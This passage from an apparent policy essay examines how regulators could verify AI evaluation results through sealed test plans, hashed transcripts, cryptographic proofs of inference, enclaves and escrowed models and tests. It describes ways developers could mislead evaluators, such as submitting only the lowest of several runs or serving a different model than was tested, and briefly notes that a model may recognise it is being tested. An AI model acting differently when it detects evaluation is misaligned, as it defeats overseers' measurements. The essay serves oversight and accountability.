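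Other groups make different trade-offs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also sample a record of the computation, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives weaker certainty. They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that handles 4,096 tokens at a time, four times FlashProve's limit, but on models about a twelfth the size. Its proofs are much larger, at 134.8 mebibytes for a sequence of that length, and it does not yet hide the weights.

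### Sealing the plan before the test

A developer can use a hash to commit to a test plan without revealing it. Suppose that on 1 March it writes a plan listing 40 tests, the hash of the model, the tools and number of attempts allowed for each test, and the score that would count as an alarm. It publishes only the hash of the plan. On 1 May it gives the regulator the plan and the results. The regulator hashes the plan, and if the result matches the published hash, it knows the plan hasn't changed since 1 March. If the results cover only 37 tests, the regulator can ask about the other three.

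This does the same job as registering a drug trial, except that the details stay secret until the developer reveals them. The developer can seal the results the same way as soon as it has them, before its managers decide what to publish.

The sealed file needs to include a long random number so that there are far too many possible files for an outsider to try. Without it, an outsider could discover a sealed score by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match, which takes a computer less than a second.

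A developer can also seal 10,000 test transcripts under one hash. It hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left, which takes 14 rounds. If the regulator then asks for transcript 3,417, the developer hands it over with 14 other hashes, and the regulator can recalculate the final hash. This would fix a weakness in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets the developer draw the sample transcripts it sends to the AI Office. If the developer had sealed all the transcripts first, officials could choose their own sample, and the developer could not swap an embarrassing transcript for a better one.

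Sealing takes almost no effort and works for a model of any size. The regulator has to trust the log's operator not to backdate entries, but if several organisations keep copies of the log, they would notice a backdated entry. The harder problem is that a hash doesn't show whether the file is true or complete. A developer could seal a forged transcript or leave out a bad run. It could also seal 27 different plans and open only the one that turned out well. Preventing that would require a rule that every plan is numbered and that the developer opens them all.

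Schnabl and colleagues' public log records the hashes of the model and the test together with the score, so nobody can later attach the score to a different model. The log would be more useful if the enclave also made an entry when it started, because an official could then see tests that began but have no recorded result.

### Giving a neutral party the model, the test or the transcripts

A hash can show that someone changed a file, but it can't bring back a file the developer has deleted. Under escrowed access, a neutral party keeps the file itself and uses or releases it only on agreed terms.

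Suppose a developer deposits a model with an escrow holder in March and replaces it in May. In June, researchers find a much better way to draw out a model's hacking skills. The holder can run the new method on the March version and show the regulator what the original tests missed. With hashes and proofs alone, the regulator could establish only that the original low score was genuine.

Storage is cheap, since a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each. Running the model takes more equipment. Anthropic's comparison for FlashProve used eight H100 GPUs to serve Maverick. Protecting the model would probably cost the most, because a thief who broke into the holder's systems could steal the weights of every developer that stored a model there. One precaution is to encrypt the model and divide the key between the developer, the holder and the regulator so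 that any two of them can open it. Then no single party can release the model, and the developer alone can't block a test.

Developers have been reluctant to share their models' weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its test secret. Their temporary substitute is an enclave, a machine that holds both the model and the questions during the test and then shuts down.

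Holding the hidden test is easier, and organisations such as MLCommons already keep private questions. The holder has to guard them from the developer as well as the public. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. A sponsor with access to the questions can weaken this protection, as happened when OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath problems.

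Escrowed transcripts would help most when the public version of a report leaves out evidence. Under SB 53, each company stores its own unredacted reports. If a neutral party had held the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, the House of Commons committee could have asked that party to send a reviewer instead of asking Anthropic for the file. This would have worked only if Anthropic had agreed to such reviews when it deposited the evidence.

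Escrow requires more trust in people than the other techniques do. The holder has to be honest, competent and secure, and it needs an income that doesn't depend on pleasing developers.

### What a signed score of 12% settles

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 15% or more on a hidden hacking test of 100 tasks, and it receives a score of 12% signed by an enclave. If the chip and the software are sound, the regulator can be certain that the model with the reported hash scored 12% on the test with the reported hash, and that nobody changed the score in the report or substituted a weaker model during the test.

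Several other things could still be wrong.

| What the signed score leaves open | Technique that helps most | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether customers use the model that took the test | Attestation or proofs for customers' replies | Whether different filters or tools change the danger |
| Whether the testers drew out its full ability | Escrow of the model, so that others can try | When the testers have tried hard enough |
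| Whether the test measures the danger | Escrow of the test, so that experts can read it | Whether success at the tasks predicts real harm |
| Whether the developer left out other runs | Escrow of the test, with a sealed plan | Whether there was a good reason to discard a run |

The developer could have tested one model and sold another. To prevent this, the design by Schnabl and colleagues can run the customer's session in an enclave that runs only a model whose hash matches the audit. Companies have begun to offer some of what this requires. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions are approved.

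The regulator could also ask for FlashProve proofs of a random sample of replies, since the provider makes the proofs afterwards and needn't know in advance which replies will be chosen. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of its replies, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those replies. The regulator couldn't do this until the method can handle ordinary customers' replies.

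A holder with an escrowed copy of the model can check results using less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity that show whether someone changed the model or the prompt. The provider would store a fingerprint with each reply, and the holder could rerun a sample and compare the fingerprints.

To confirm that customers get the tested product, the regulator would need a hash of the filters and other software around the model, as well as proof that the weights match. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, for example, differ only in their safeguards, so a proof that covered only the weights could not distinguish them.

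A signature is not evidence that the elicitation was adequate. Meta's low scores on its 2024 hacking tests were genuine, and an enclave would have signed them, even though the models lacked the tools an attacker would have. If the regulator can have an independent team work on the escrowed model for a few weeks, it will learn more from that team's score, whether it is 14% or 60%, than from any further proof of the first score.

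Cryptography also cannot establish whether a test is relevant. Outside experts have to judge whether a real attacker would need the skills involved, which they can do by reading the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement. A signature cannot rule out evaluation awareness either. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still reads them and may recognise that it is being tested.

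Omitted runs can mislead a regulator even if every submitted score is genuine. Suppose the model solves each task 16% of the time, which is above the regulator's limit. If the developer ran the test five times and submitted only the lowest score, that score would average about 12%. A sealed plan would show that the developer had promised one run, but wouldn't reveal the four private ones. The regulator is much better protected if only a neutral holder has the questions. The developer then can't run the test without the holder, who can report all five runs.

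### Whether proof can replace trust

Radar Digital describes FlashProve as replacing trust in a provider with mathematical proof. Miller says enclaves similarly aim to remove the need to trust a provider's promises about customers' data. These techniques can replace trust when the claim is narrow. For example, an attested score could have shown which version of o3 OpenAI had tested, or which version of Llama 4 had earned its rank on LMArena, and settled those disputes on the first day.

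But these tools verify computation, not judgement. Radar Digital itself adds that proving which model gave an answer doesn't prove that the answer is true. At Wirecard, the forger could not have imitated the banks' confirmations if the banks had signed them with a secure digital key. But the trustee's letters really did come from the trustee, so a signature would only have made a worthless statement look more credible.

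Some of the most important evidence about AI does not involve a computation that anyone could prove. For example, an enclave could have signed the tally of Anthropic's staff survey, but the signature would not have shown how wide a range the survey's lowest answer covered.

The reply is the stronger argument about whether a model is safe, but the tools still matter. In the first section's example, attested scores and a complete record of runs could cut the chance that the model is dangerous after the half-candid developer's clean report from 13% to 5%, by preventing concealment. They would not reduce the 14% chance that remained after the candid developer's weak test. A regulator who receives signed results can therefore spend less effort checking whether the developer is lying and more checking whether the test was any good.

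Sealed test plans and escrowed questions work with today's computers and with models of any size. A regulator could ask for both before the next major release, without waiting for faster cryptographic proofs or larger secure enclaves.
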